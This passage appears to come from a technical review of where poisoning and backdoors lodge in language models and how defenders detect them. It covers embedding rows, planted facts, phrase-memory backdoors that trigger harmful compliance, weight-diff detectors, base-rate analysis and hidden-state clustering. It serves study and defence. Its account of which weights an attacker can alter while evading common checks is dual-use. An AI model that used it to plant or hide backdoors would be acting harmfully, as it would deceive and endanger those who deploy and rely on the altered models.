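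A swap test on this model would give the opposite of Shen and colleagues' result, since all the layers are clean. The two studies are compatible because Yang and colleagues showed that a row can hold a backdoor when the attacker changes nothing else, while Shen and colleagues showed where a backdoor went when every weight could change. The attack on the row also used a learning rate at least a thousand times higher than the clean fine-tuning of the same models, so ordinary training might never move a row that far. Jiang and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning data measurably shifted trigger rows in BERT, but a row can move without carrying the backdoor.

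### Hidden states that change while weights look normal

In *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Embeddings*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) studied an attacker who acts only through data. They fine-tuned clean and poisoned versions of two code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, to detect vulnerable C functions. Renamed variables in the poisoned training data served as triggers. The attacks succeeded on 99.10% and 98.12% of triggered functions.

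The researchers then took the final hidden state that summarises each function and plotted these vectors in two dimensions. In the clean models, triggered and ordinary functions were mixed together. In the poisoned models, the triggered functions formed about six separate groups, and the researchers had used six kinds of trigger. A defender could try to use this grouping to detect poisoning, but the researchers already knew which samples were triggered.

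The weights that compute attention showed no comparable change, and their distributions looked almost identical in the clean and poisoned models. The researchers next subtracted the pretrained weights to see how far fine-tuning had moved each model. In CodeBERT, poisoned training moved slightly more weights away from their pretrained values than clean training did, but in CodeT5 it moved fewer. Because the difference went in opposite directions in the two models, it can't serve as a general test for poisoning.

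The attention weights may still contain part of the backdoor. A histogram shows how many weights have each value, but not which ones, so a small coordinated change can leave it looking the same. The researchers compared the plots by eye, with one clean and one poisoned version of each model, and didn't examine the embedding table or the other weights in the layers. Their results show that a backdoor can be obvious in a model's hidden states but invisible in a summary of its weights.

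A changed hidden state also doesn't show which weights changed. The vector after layer 12 depends on the embedding table and all twelve layers, so a change in any of them could have shifted it.

### Planted facts, layer by layer

False facts are a useful comparison because they have no trigger and involve ordinary words. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 items, such as the capital of France. Each item had a true answer and a plausible false one, and the researchers varied the share of texts that gave the false answer.

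They measured the model's preference as

ΔLL = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer),

which is negative when the model finds the false answer more likely. To follow the preference through the layers, they used a method called the logit lens. It takes the hidden state after each layer, applies the model's output table as if that layer were the last, and compares the scores for the first token of each answer.

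| Share of training texts with the false answer | Answers that were false, across model sizes | Average score for true minus false in the last layers (3B model) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the "over 55%" figure for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support it only from 90% to 100%.

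On average, the preference turned negative mainly in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the 3B model. This varied a lot between items: the model came to favour one false answer as early as layer 9, but favoured the true answer to another item until layer 26. During training, preferences tended to stay steady and then flip quickly, so a defender who tests a few early checkpoints could see a stable, correct answer shortly before it changes.

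The logit lens shows the layer where a preference becomes readable, but the preference may begin in an earlier layer, so the researchers also used activation patching. They ran a clean model and a poisoned model on the same question, copied the clean hidden state at the last position of the question into the poisoned model at one layer, and let the remaining layers run. This restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, with the largest effects in layers 29 to 36 of the 3B model and 19 to 24 of the 0.5B model.

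Some of the advantage of late layers comes from the patching method itself, because a later patch carries over more of the clean model's computation and leaves fewer poisoned layers to undo it. Switching off single attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, avoids this problem. In the 3B model, the heads that most influenced the preference were also mostly in later layers, but in the 0.5B model some were as early as layer 1. Churina and colleagues conclude that these parts are involved in expressing the false fact, but don't claim that they are the only parts needed.

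The findings agree with the prediction that changes involving common words sit mostly in the layers, although nobody swapped the embedding tables to check. The dose was also extreme, because the training text contained only statements about the test items, and at 100% every statement was false. At the far smaller doses that might survive the cleaning of web data, the change could be in different layers or too weak to find.

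### Lookup tables inside the layers

The prediction assumes that a model looks up single tokens once, at the start. Some models released in 2026 also look up short phrases partway through their computation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes DeepSeek's design for this, Engram. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), Engram sits just before the attention step in chosen layers, for example layers 2 and 15.

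At each position, Engram takes the phrases of two and three tokens that end there and looks up learned values for them. It can't give every phrase its own row because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 16.4 billion possible pairs, according to *Paper Summary #17*, a blog post explaining the design. Engram uses several hash functions, each of which turns the phrase into a row number in a separate table. Two phrases may share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to share rows in all of them.

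The retrieved values then pass through two learned projections, which produce a key *k* and a value *v*. The key determines how far a gate opens:

α = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*),

where *h* is the current hidden state, *d* is its length, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and Engram normalises *h* and *k* before multiplying them. It then adds α*v* to the hidden state, along with a small term that mixes in neighbouring positions. The weights that perform these steps after the lookup are called fusion parameters.

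Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model released in August 2026, uses a similar mechanism at a much larger scale. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that the model has 125 billion parameters, plus 51 billion in phrase tables that all feed into layer 2. Some writers call this mechanism per-layer embedding, a name Google also uses for the parameters that enhance each layer of its Gemma 3n model.

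These tables change the argument about common words because "river bank" now has rows that depend on the pair. A model could therefore store a trigger made of common tokens in a lookup table, before any later attention step combines them. The gradient for a row follows the same rule as for a token's row, except that it sums over every position whose phrase leads to that row. Few clean texts would change a rare phrase's rows, except those containing other phrases that share them. Weight decay, a common setting, gradually shrinks weights, but the Qwen team turned it off for its phrase tables, so unused rows wouldn't shrink that way either. Phrase tables are therefore a plausible place for poison to collect, though this is only a prediction.

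### A causal test of a backdoor in phrase memory

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a memory can hold a backdoor when the rest of the model is clean. The attacker downloads a finished model, changes only the phrase tables or fusion parameters, and distributes the result.

The first experiment used a four-layer Engram model with 14.2 million parameters to sort 64-token sequences into five classes. The first token determined the correct class. A six-token trigger in the middle was meant to make the model output the attacker's class instead. The attacker could change the 72 table rows that the trigger's phrases mapped to and all 270,336 fusion parameters. Over three runs, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of triggered inputs. The model output the attacker's class for only 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%.

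The researchers then changed one step of the computation at a time, while the trigger stayed in the input:

| Change to the backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96.60% |
| Look up the rows for the matching clean input | 0.13% |
| Restore the clean values in the retrieved rows | 0.15% |
| Close the gates at the trigger | 0.32% |
| Restore the memory's clean output around the trigger | 0.08% |
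| Restore the clean gates only | 95.07% |
| Restore the clean projected values only | 8.90% |

The attack therefore needs the lookup, the altered values and a gate that lets them through. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in hidden states, because the researchers intervened on each step and saw the behaviour disappear. In the last two rows, the clean gates worked almost as well as the altered ones, which rules out the explanation that the gate had learned to detect the trigger. The harmful content was mainly in the projected values, and the gate only had to stay open enough to let them through.

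The effect depended mainly on the first layer. Restoring the memory's output there cut success to 0.12%, while restoring it in any one of the other three layers left success above 94%.

When the researchers combined backdoored tables with clean fusion parameters, the attack succeeded 0.85% of the time. With clean tables and backdoored fusion parameters, it succeeded 0.10% of the time, so the backdoor in this model depended on both parts. But when they froze the tables from the start and trained only the fusion parameters, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time. A swap test shows where the backdoor is in one particular model. The same backdoor could be somewhere else in another model, so finding a clean table in one is no reason to skip checking the fusion parameters in the next.

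In the small model, altering shared rows also affected clean inputs. Of 20,000 clean inputs, 42.0% used at least one of the 72 altered rows. The damage from those 72 rows was small, but accuracy on clean inputs fell to 89.3% when the attacker could alter about 39,000 rows. Yang and colleagues' edit of a rare word's row in BERT had almost no such side effect, because no other word used that row.

### The same attack on a full-sized model

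For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Fogel and colleagues left the phrase tables alone and changed only the fusion parameters, which make up 0.019% of the model. The goal was to make it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They trained a separate version for each of two sets of requests and tested it on requests it had not seen, wrapped in a standard jailbreak prompt:

| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
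|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Clean model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

These rates leave out answers that agreed to help but contained nothing harmful. Counting them would raise the last AdvBench figure to 84.0%. A person who reviewed all 165 triggered answers disagreed with the automatic judge on two. On 100 harmless factual questions, the AdvBench version scored 84.0% without the trigger, compared with 87.0% for the clean model. This difference could be due to chance.

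The test sets are small, but the difference the trigger makes is far too large to be chance. A second trigger, made of ordinary words, gave 67.0% on HarmBench. The researchers didn't repeat their step-by-step interventions on Qwen, so the causal account applies only to the small model. But the Qwen result shows that an attacker can plant a working backdoor in a large model without changing its token embeddings, phrase tables or attention weights. A defender who compared only those parts with the originals would find no difference.

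None of this shows that poisoned text ends up in phrase memory, because the attacker edited the weights directly and chose which ones could change. To find out where a model stores what it learns from poisoned text in a web crawl, researchers would have to pretrain a model with phrase memory on poisoned documents, train a matched control on clean documents, and swap the two models' phrase memories.

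The proposed defence targets the same kind of attacker. The publisher of a model computes a cryptographic hash of every file and signs the list. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and rejects the model if any file is missing, added or altered. In a test on the full Qwen model, this verifier accepted the original and rejected the backdoored copy. It identified exactly the six blocks of fusion parameters that the attack had changed, which a check of the phrase tables alone would have missed.

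The verifier can only show that a model is the one its publisher signed. It can't detect changes made in memory after the check, or signatures made with a stolen key. It also doesn't help against poisoned training data, because a developer who unknowingly trained on it would sign the backdoored model, and every copy would pass.

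## Checking the embedding table and other weights

A signature check can't rule out tampering in a model that someone else has fine-tuned, because fine-tuning changes the weights even without tampering. The defender has to decide whether the changes look like those of ordinary training. How well this works depends on whether the defender has a trusted earlier version of the model, the training data, or only the weights.

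### Finding rows that moved too far

A defender who has a trusted earlier version of the model can start by comparing the files and, if they differ, list which matrices changed and by how much. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) recommend this comparison in *Lazare, veni foras* because fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an attacker who edits a few neurons changes a few vectors a lot.

The defender can also use the list to decide which checks to run. If the embedding table is identical in both models, as it usually is after LoRA fine-tuning, the defender can skip it and check the layers.

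If the table did change, the defender can measure how far each row moved. Let δᵢ be the suspect model's row for token *i* minus the trusted model's row, and ‖δᵢ‖ the length of that difference. Ranking tokens by ‖δᵢ‖ alone would mostly put common words at the top, because training updates a row when its token appears. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) derive, under simplifying assumptions, that the distance grows roughly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. By that rule, a word that occurs a million times in a reference corpus would move about 4.6 times as far as one that occurs 20 times, with no adversary involved. Their method, E-PUR, therefore ranks words by

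‖δᵢ‖ / log max(*f*ᵢ, 20),

where *f*ᵢ is the word's frequency in a large collection of normal text. The floor of 20 keeps the divisor from getting close to zero for very rare words. A rare trigger word occurs far more often in the poisoned data than in normal text, so its row moves further than its normal frequency predicts. In a backdoored BERT sentiment classifier, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and the other words scored below 0.1.

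By the same reasoning, the score could raise false alarms. A drug's name is rare in general text but may occur thousands of times in a medical dataset, so its row would also move further than expected. Basing the expected movement on counts from the fine-tuning data would correct for this, but it would also make a frequent trigger look normal. It is better to compare the model with clean models fine-tuned on similar data. A trigger made of very common words is hard to find with either method, because their rows move a long way in any fine-tuning.

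E-PUR resets the 200 highest-scoring rows to their trusted values. It does this to every model, including clean ones, so it repairs models without testing whether they are poisoned. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tried it on seven backdoored versions of a BERT classifier for film reviews. They combined it with fine-pruning, which sets some weights to zero and then trains the model on clean examples. Fine-pruning alone left all seven backdoors working 100% of the time. Adding E-PUR cut the success rate to about 11% on average for the three backdoors whose attackers had directly manipulated the trigger word's row. The other four, which came from ordinary training on poisoned reviews, still worked 100% of the time.

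Those four backdoors must have been at least partly in the layers, which could still detect the trigger from its original row. To remove them, the researchers also replaced a random selection of the other weights with trusted ones and fine-tuned the model on 64 clean reviews. The average success rate of all seven backdoors fell to 16.64%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 91.70% to 89.53%. The repair was less reliable on harder tasks. In a classifier for duplicate questions, one backdoor still succeeded 88.71% of the time.

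### Reading changes in the layers

Layers have no row for each token, but a defender can still calculate how strongly a change in the layers affects a given token. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. Let Δ*W* be the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference, and let *x*[*k*] be the vector that token *k* usually brings to that layer, measured on the trusted base model. The effect on the token is

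σ(*k*) = the average of ‖Δ*W* *x*[*k*]‖ over the matrices that read the token's vector.

Ranking tokens by σ has the same problem as ranking them by raw row movement. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, and the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates σ for pairs of clean fine-tuned models and standardises each token's score:

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*),

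where μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the token's mean and standard deviation across the clean pairs. Five clean models and a separate reference are enough. The highest-scoring token was part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Khilar had fixed the method's rules before running this test. However, the 14 models used only six different triggers, and the models had at most a few hundred million parameters. The method also ignores tokens that are short or contain anything other than letters, so it would miss a trigger made entirely of digits.

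A ranking always has a highest-scoring token, even for a clean model, so the defender needs a separate threshold for deciding whether there is a backdoor. Khilar flagged two of six clean models using the unadjusted score, and none after adjusting for the overall size of each model's update. The method also doesn't locate the backdoor. Restoring every weight the method had examined still left the attack working 97% of the time.

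Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the output a backdoor causes rather than its trigger. A script compared each fine-tuned model with its base and wrote a one-page list of the tokens that the changed weights affected most, noting how many clean models showed the same effect. A language model then read the page along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The main backdoor made a coding model with 270 million parameters send web requests to the wrong host. The language model reading the pages flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said that the new host was intended, the language model flagged only one of the 47.

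The method was much worse at finding other changes. It missed all 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the host name, and all 48 that used LoRA. Running the models gave better results. When the same reader saw a page showing how the fine-tuned model's predictions on six example tasks differed from the base model's, it flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 with LoRA. The reader may not have been necessary, since a simple script applying fixed rules to the same page did almost as well.

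Bulut also reports an earlier experiment in which comparison with a matched clean model made detection much better. A language model that could analyse the weights with its own code identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, but it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it had to judge each model alone.

LoRA weights usually come in a separate file, called an adapter, that contains the whole change to the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarised each adapter with 20 statistics about its changes to the attention weights. A classifier trained on clean and poisoned adapters labelled all the test adapters correctly, across three families of models. But a defender needs many labelled examples to train such a classifier, and can't expect it to recognise every new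 kind of attack. Khilar cites other work in which a similar approach's score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

### Backdoor Token Unlearning

A developer who has the suspect dataset can retrain on it in a way that makes a trigger easier to detect. In Backdoor Token Unlearning, Jiang and colleagues freeze the other layers and train only the embedding table, so any link the model learns between a trigger word and the attacker's label must be stored in the table's rows.

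In a BERT experiment with 10% poisoned data, the embedding rows of rare trigger words moved almost 0.1 further than those of clean words when only the embedding table was trained. When the whole model was trained, the gap was only about 0.01. These are rough figures for one attack, but the tenfold difference matters for anyone inspecting a finished model, because developers normally train the other layers too. A trigger that would stand out in a table-only test may therefore leave only a slight trace in the released model.

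Detection takes three rounds. If *E* is the table before training and *E*′ the table afterwards, each round ranks every token *t* by

*s*(*t*) = ‖*E*′[*t*] − *E*[*t*]‖

and flags the tokens whose rows moved furthest.

1. The first round trains the table inside the full model, with everything else frozen.
2. The second removes the layers and trains the table with only the final classifier attached, so the model has to judge a text from its words with hardly any context.
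3. The third repeats this after deleting the words that the second round flagged. Weaker clues then have to account for the labels, which is meant to expose more complex triggers.

The method treats any token flagged in any round as suspicious. The share flagged per round, α, is set to 0.05, but the paper's notation is ambiguous. The stated range for α is 0 to 1, which suggests a fraction, so 0.05 would mean 5%, or about 1,526 of BERT's 30,522 tokens. However, the formula multiplies the vocabulary size by "α%", which would make the share 0.05%, or about 15 tokens. The smaller number better fits the paper's remark that the method replaces "only a small number of tokens". Because the two readings differ a hundredfold, anyone who reproduces the method should report the number of tokens flagged per round as well as α.

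The next step is to remove the backdoor without losing everything useful in the flagged rows. The researchers calculate the average movement over the whole vocabulary *V*,

*d̄* = (1/|*V*|) Σ ‖*E*′[*t*] − *E*[*t*]‖,

and then check each of the 768 numbers in a flagged row separately:

- If |*E*′[*t*]ᵢ − *E*[*t*]ᵢ| < *d̄*, number *i* keeps its trained value.
- Otherwise, it takes the value of the same number in the row for the padding token, which fills unused space and carries no meaning.

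This threshold is high for a single number, because *d̄* is the average distance that whole rows move. If a row's movement were spread evenly over its 768 numbers, the row would have to move √768, or about 28, times the average distance before the method replaced any of them. In practice *d̄* may be quite low, because the average includes the rows of all the words that never occur in a small dataset, and those rows hardly move. After the replacement, the researchers fine-tune the model on a small amount of clean data to repair any damage.

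The method cut the attack's success rate below 10% on all three datasets tested, which covered sentiment, offensive language and news topics. This held for both rare trigger words and a fixed trigger sentence. The method also weakened backdoors triggered by a writing style or a sentence structure, apparently because these relied on particular words such as "when" and "if". It usually had little effect on ordinary accuracy. Accuracy fell more with rare trigger words than with the trigger sentence, because the method flagged more harmless words.

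Most of these tests used BERT. The tests on GPT-2, RoBERTa and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 covered only film reviews, again with 10% of the data poisoned. All the tasks were classification, where every text has one label and a trigger can predict it directly. Nobody has shown that the method works on pretraining data, where the poison rate is far lower and the model has to predict every next token. Retraining the table on trillions of tokens would also take a lot of compute. Like E-PUR, the method always flags a fixed share of the vocabulary, so a flag alone is not evidence of poison.

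### Odd rows that nobody planted

A defender with only the weights can still look for unusual rows in the embedding table, but many tokens have unusual rows for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Developers often build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens in the vocabulary rarely or never occur in training. These under-trained tokens are also called glitch tokens, because they may cause a model to misread them or produce nonsense. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

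Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, search for such tokens in the weights. If a model has separate input and output tables, they look for input rows with a small length, because the row of an unused token stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. Row length is a poorer guide if the model uses one table for both, but the rows of unused tokens then all move in a similar direction. The researchers therefore average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, call the result *u*, and calculate

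*C*(*k*) = 1 − cos(*E*[*k*], *u*)

for each token *k*. A value near 0 means that the token's row points the same way as the unused ones. They then take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and give the model prompts that should make it repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the measures closely followed how often each token occurred in training. The number of confirmed tokens also depends heavily on how well the tokeniser matches the training data. Pythia and OLMo use nearly the same tokeniser, built from a dataset called The Pile. Pythia was also trained on The Pile and had 14 confirmed tokens, while OLMo was trained on other data and had 178.

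Data cleaning can leave a row untrained even if its token is very common elsewhere. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-2 had apparently never trained on the tab character, and they suspect a mismatch in how its developers normalised text. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports 4.3 million tabs in a sample of a million texts from The Pile, but none in a sample of the same size from OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. If extraction or cleaning removes a character from every document, its row will look odd even if the data is clean.

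A single document can also produce odd tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to one file that demonstrated very long variable names in Java. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that variable names and their parts account for 44% of the under-trained tokens it found in a version of StarCoder2. A defender could mistake such a token for a trigger because it is a strange string with an abnormal row and erratic behaviour.

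Language models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in several models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. It classed 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% of that of Qwen3.8-27B as glitch tokens. These figures are far higher than Land and Bartolo's because failing any one task was enough, and a model can miscount the letters in a token that it otherwise understands. They therefore don't measure the share of embedding rows that are untrained. A defender who treated every oddly behaving token as a possible trigger would have to investigate all of these tokens.

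A check that flags any unusual row will catch both under-trained tokens and backdoors. How far the row has moved helps to separate them, because an under-trained row has moved too little, while a row that holds a backdoor has usually moved too much for its token's frequency. The defender can count the token in the training data or look up its row in a clean model with the same tokeniser and data. If the token is under-trained in the clean model but has a normal-looking row in the suspect model, somebody trained the suspect model on that token or edited its row. There may still be an innocent reason, such as a new dataset that includes more computer code.

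### What an alarm means when tampering is rare

Defenders can also check the layers without a trusted copy. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own attack, which rewrites a few little-used neurons in a model's last layer. Each neuron has some weights that determine when it responds and others that determine what it adds to the model's prediction. The detector checks for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small, or point strongly towards a particular output token. It combines five such measurements into a probability that someone has edited the model.

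The researchers trained the detector on 151 models and tested it on 66 others. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). The probability that a flagged model has been edited also depends on how common tampering is.

Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models and attackers have edited 100 of them, or 1 in 1,000. The detector would flag about 91 of these. It would also flag 9.7% of the 99,900 clean models, or about 9,690. Of the roughly 9,780 flagged models, only 91 would be edited, which is about 0.9%. In general, if *p* is the share of models that attackers have edited, the share of flagged models that are really edited is

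0.914*p* / (0.914*p* + 0.097(1 − *p*)).

The table gives this share for three values of *p*. It also includes Bulut's language-model reader and an audit in which Zeng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine their models:

| Test | Tampered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flags that are correct if 1 in 1,000 is tampered with | If 1 in 100 | If 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-measurement detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% | 9% | 51% |
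| Language model reading a summary of weight changes | 85.1% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 28% | 81% |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 43% | 89% |

The tests with fewer false alarms do better here even though they miss more tampered models. The table can't be used to rank the methods, because Bulut's models had a different kind of backdoor and the reader also had a trusted base for comparison. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. With only 31 clean models, the detector's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%. If that rate were 2% and 1 model in 1,000 were edited, about 4% of the detector's flags would be correct.

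At that rate of tampering, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 clean models for half of its flags to be correct. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. None of these studies tested close to that many.

A test's false-alarm rate also depends on how it treats uncertain cases. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The scanner raised no false alarms and missed one backdoor if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, but every clean model was a false alarm if "suspicious" counts too. GPT-6 Astra reached no decision on 102 of the 103 clean models, so its low false-alarm rate doesn't mean it could recognise a clean model.

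A flag from the five-measurement detector still multiplies the odds of tampering by about nine, so it helps in choosing which models to examine more closely. A second test helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two checks that both react to unusual rows could flag the same glitch token, and their agreement would add little evidence. A pass is harder to interpret, because Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on their own kind of edit. The detector examines only the last layer's neurons, so it could easily miss a backdoor in the embedding table or an earlier layer. Attackers could also design their edits to avoid it.

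## Checking hidden states for separated or shifted examples

Most checks on weights examine a model without running it, but a defender can also run text through the model and study its hidden states. If a trigger changes the output, it must also change some of the hidden states that lead to that output, wherever the backdoor is in the weights. Hussain and colleagues saw such a change in their poisoned code models, but they already knew which functions contained triggers, and a defender usually doesn't.

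The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the trained model.
2. Record each example's hidden state at a chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over the text.
3. Sort the examples into groups that should be alike, such as those with the same label.
4. Look in each group for a small set of examples that stands apart from the rest.

Checking hidden states can only find poison that is in the collection being checked. Clean text usually won't expose a backdoored model, because it doesn't activate the backdoor.

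### Two clusters or one unusual direction

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a model can give a poisoned example and a clean one the same label for different reasons, and that its hidden states should reflect the difference. For example, a model may call one film review negative because it contains complaints and another because it contains the trigger. They recorded the last hidden layer's output for each example, compressed each vector to ten numbers and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide each label's examples into two clusters.

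In the text experiment, 10% of the reviews labelled negative were positive reviews with a trigger added. Clustering the hidden states separated clean from poisoned reviews perfectly, into groups of 4,798 and 479. On images of handwritten digits, clustering the raw inputs reached an average F1 score of only 15.8%, compared with nearly 100% for hidden states.

The difficulty is that k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison. One clue is size, since poison should form the smaller cluster and clean data tends to split more evenly. Another is the silhouette score, which is higher when the clusters are compact and far apart. Neither is fully reliable:

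| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Handwritten 4s | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Handwritten 2s | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a new model without the suspicious cluster and using it to label the examples they had left out. The new model correctly labeled 95% of the poisoned reviews as positive. This test needs labeled data, which ordinary pretraining text doesn't provide.

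Clean data can also cause false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that many entirely clean sets of images had higher silhouette scores than sets containing backdoor samples. These backdoors were weaknesses that the researchers found in ordinary models, not ones that an attacker had planted, so missing them is weak evidence about how well the score detects poison. The high scores for clean data are still a reason not to use a fixed threshold.

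Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for an unusual direction instead of a cluster. Let *h*ᵢ be the hidden state of example *i*, *h̄* the average for its label, and *v* the direction in which the label's hidden states vary most. Each example gets the score

τᵢ = ((*h*ᵢ − *h̄*) · *v*)².

If poison has pushed some examples far in one direction, *v* should point roughly that way and the poisoned examples should have the highest scores. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. The defender removes one and a half times the largest number of poisoned examples they expect, so the method deletes some examples even from clean data.

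The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training images per label. In their hardest example, they added 250 poisoned images to one label and the filter missed 57, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The rate for a network trained without poisoned images was 1.2%. With 500 poisoned images the filter missed 7, and in many other runs it missed none.

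### Why the dose matters

The spectral method worked better with 500 poisoned images than with 250, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the poison shifts their hidden states by a vector *δ*. The overall average then moves by ε*δ*. The clean examples lie ε‖*δ*‖ from the new average and the poisoned ones (1 − ε)‖*δ*‖ from it, on the other side. These distances add to the variance along *δ*:

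(1 − ε)(ε‖*δ*‖)² + ε((1 − ε)‖*δ*‖)² = ε(1 − ε)‖*δ*‖².

If the examples naturally have variance *s*² in that direction, the total is

*s*² + ε(1 − ε)‖*δ*‖².

Tran and colleagues derive the same term for the full covariance matrix. The method uses the direction of greatest variance, so the poison stands out only if this total exceeds λ, the largest variance that clean data has in any direction. That variance may come from an ordinary property such as text length.

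Take *s*² = 1 and λ = 3. The table gives the total variance for a shift of 5, which is five natural standard deviations, and the shift that poison would need in order to stand out:

| Share of examples that are poison | Variance along *δ* when ‖*δ*‖ = 5 | Shift needed to exceed λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.25 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 1.25 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1.025 | 45 |
| 0.00016% | 1.00004 | about 1,100 |

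A shift of 5 is visible at a poison share of 10% but not at 0.1%, although each poisoned example has moved just as far. The last row is the share of all tokens that came from the 250 documents that backdoored Souly and colleagues' largest model. Attacks can also work at shares in between. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack tested on code models succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

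A shift that stands out can also be too small to sort the examples reliably. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the poison if ‖*δ*‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within the clean and the poisoned groups. With σ² = 3 and a 10% share of poison, this condition requires a shift of about 13, but the method often works with smaller shifts.

The extra variance is also zero when ε = 1, because every example is then poisoned and they all shift together, leaving no minority to separate. This may help explain why activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE made so little difference to Phantom Transfer, whose main datasets were entirely poisoned.

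### Estimating the normal spread first

SPECTRE tries to remove the natural variance that hides the poison. Hayase (2026), in *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems*, describes the method in three stages. It first reduces the hidden states to their *k* most variable directions. It then estimates the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean examples, using statistics designed to give nearly the right answer even when some of the data is corrupt. With these it rescales each reduced vector *h*:

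*h̃* = Σ̂^(−1/2)(*h* − μ̂).

This step, called whitening, gives clean data a variance of about 1 in every direction, so λ falls to about the level of *s*² and a much smaller excess becomes detectable. The last stage scores each example by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions with excess variance. It can therefore catch several triggers that shift examples in different directions, whereas the spectral method scores examples along only one direction.

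These are the attack success rates after each defence for one simple trigger on CIFAR-10, where the target label has 5,000 clean images:

| Poisoned images | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 82.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral defence made the model more vulnerable than it was with no defence, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. In a separate test, SPECTRE's scoring removed none of the 125 poisoned images without whitening. It removed 51 after whitening with an ordinary covariance matrix, which the poison distorts, and 124 after whitening with the robust covariance estimate.

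The method still depends on the choice of *k* and of layer. If *k* is too small, the compression may discard the direction that contains the poison, and if *k* is too large, there are too few examples to estimate the covariance well. No fixed value worked in every test, so SPECTRE tries many and keeps the one with the highest average outlier score. An early layer may not yet have computed the feature that distinguishes the poison, while a late layer may have mixed it with features the model uses for ordinary inputs.

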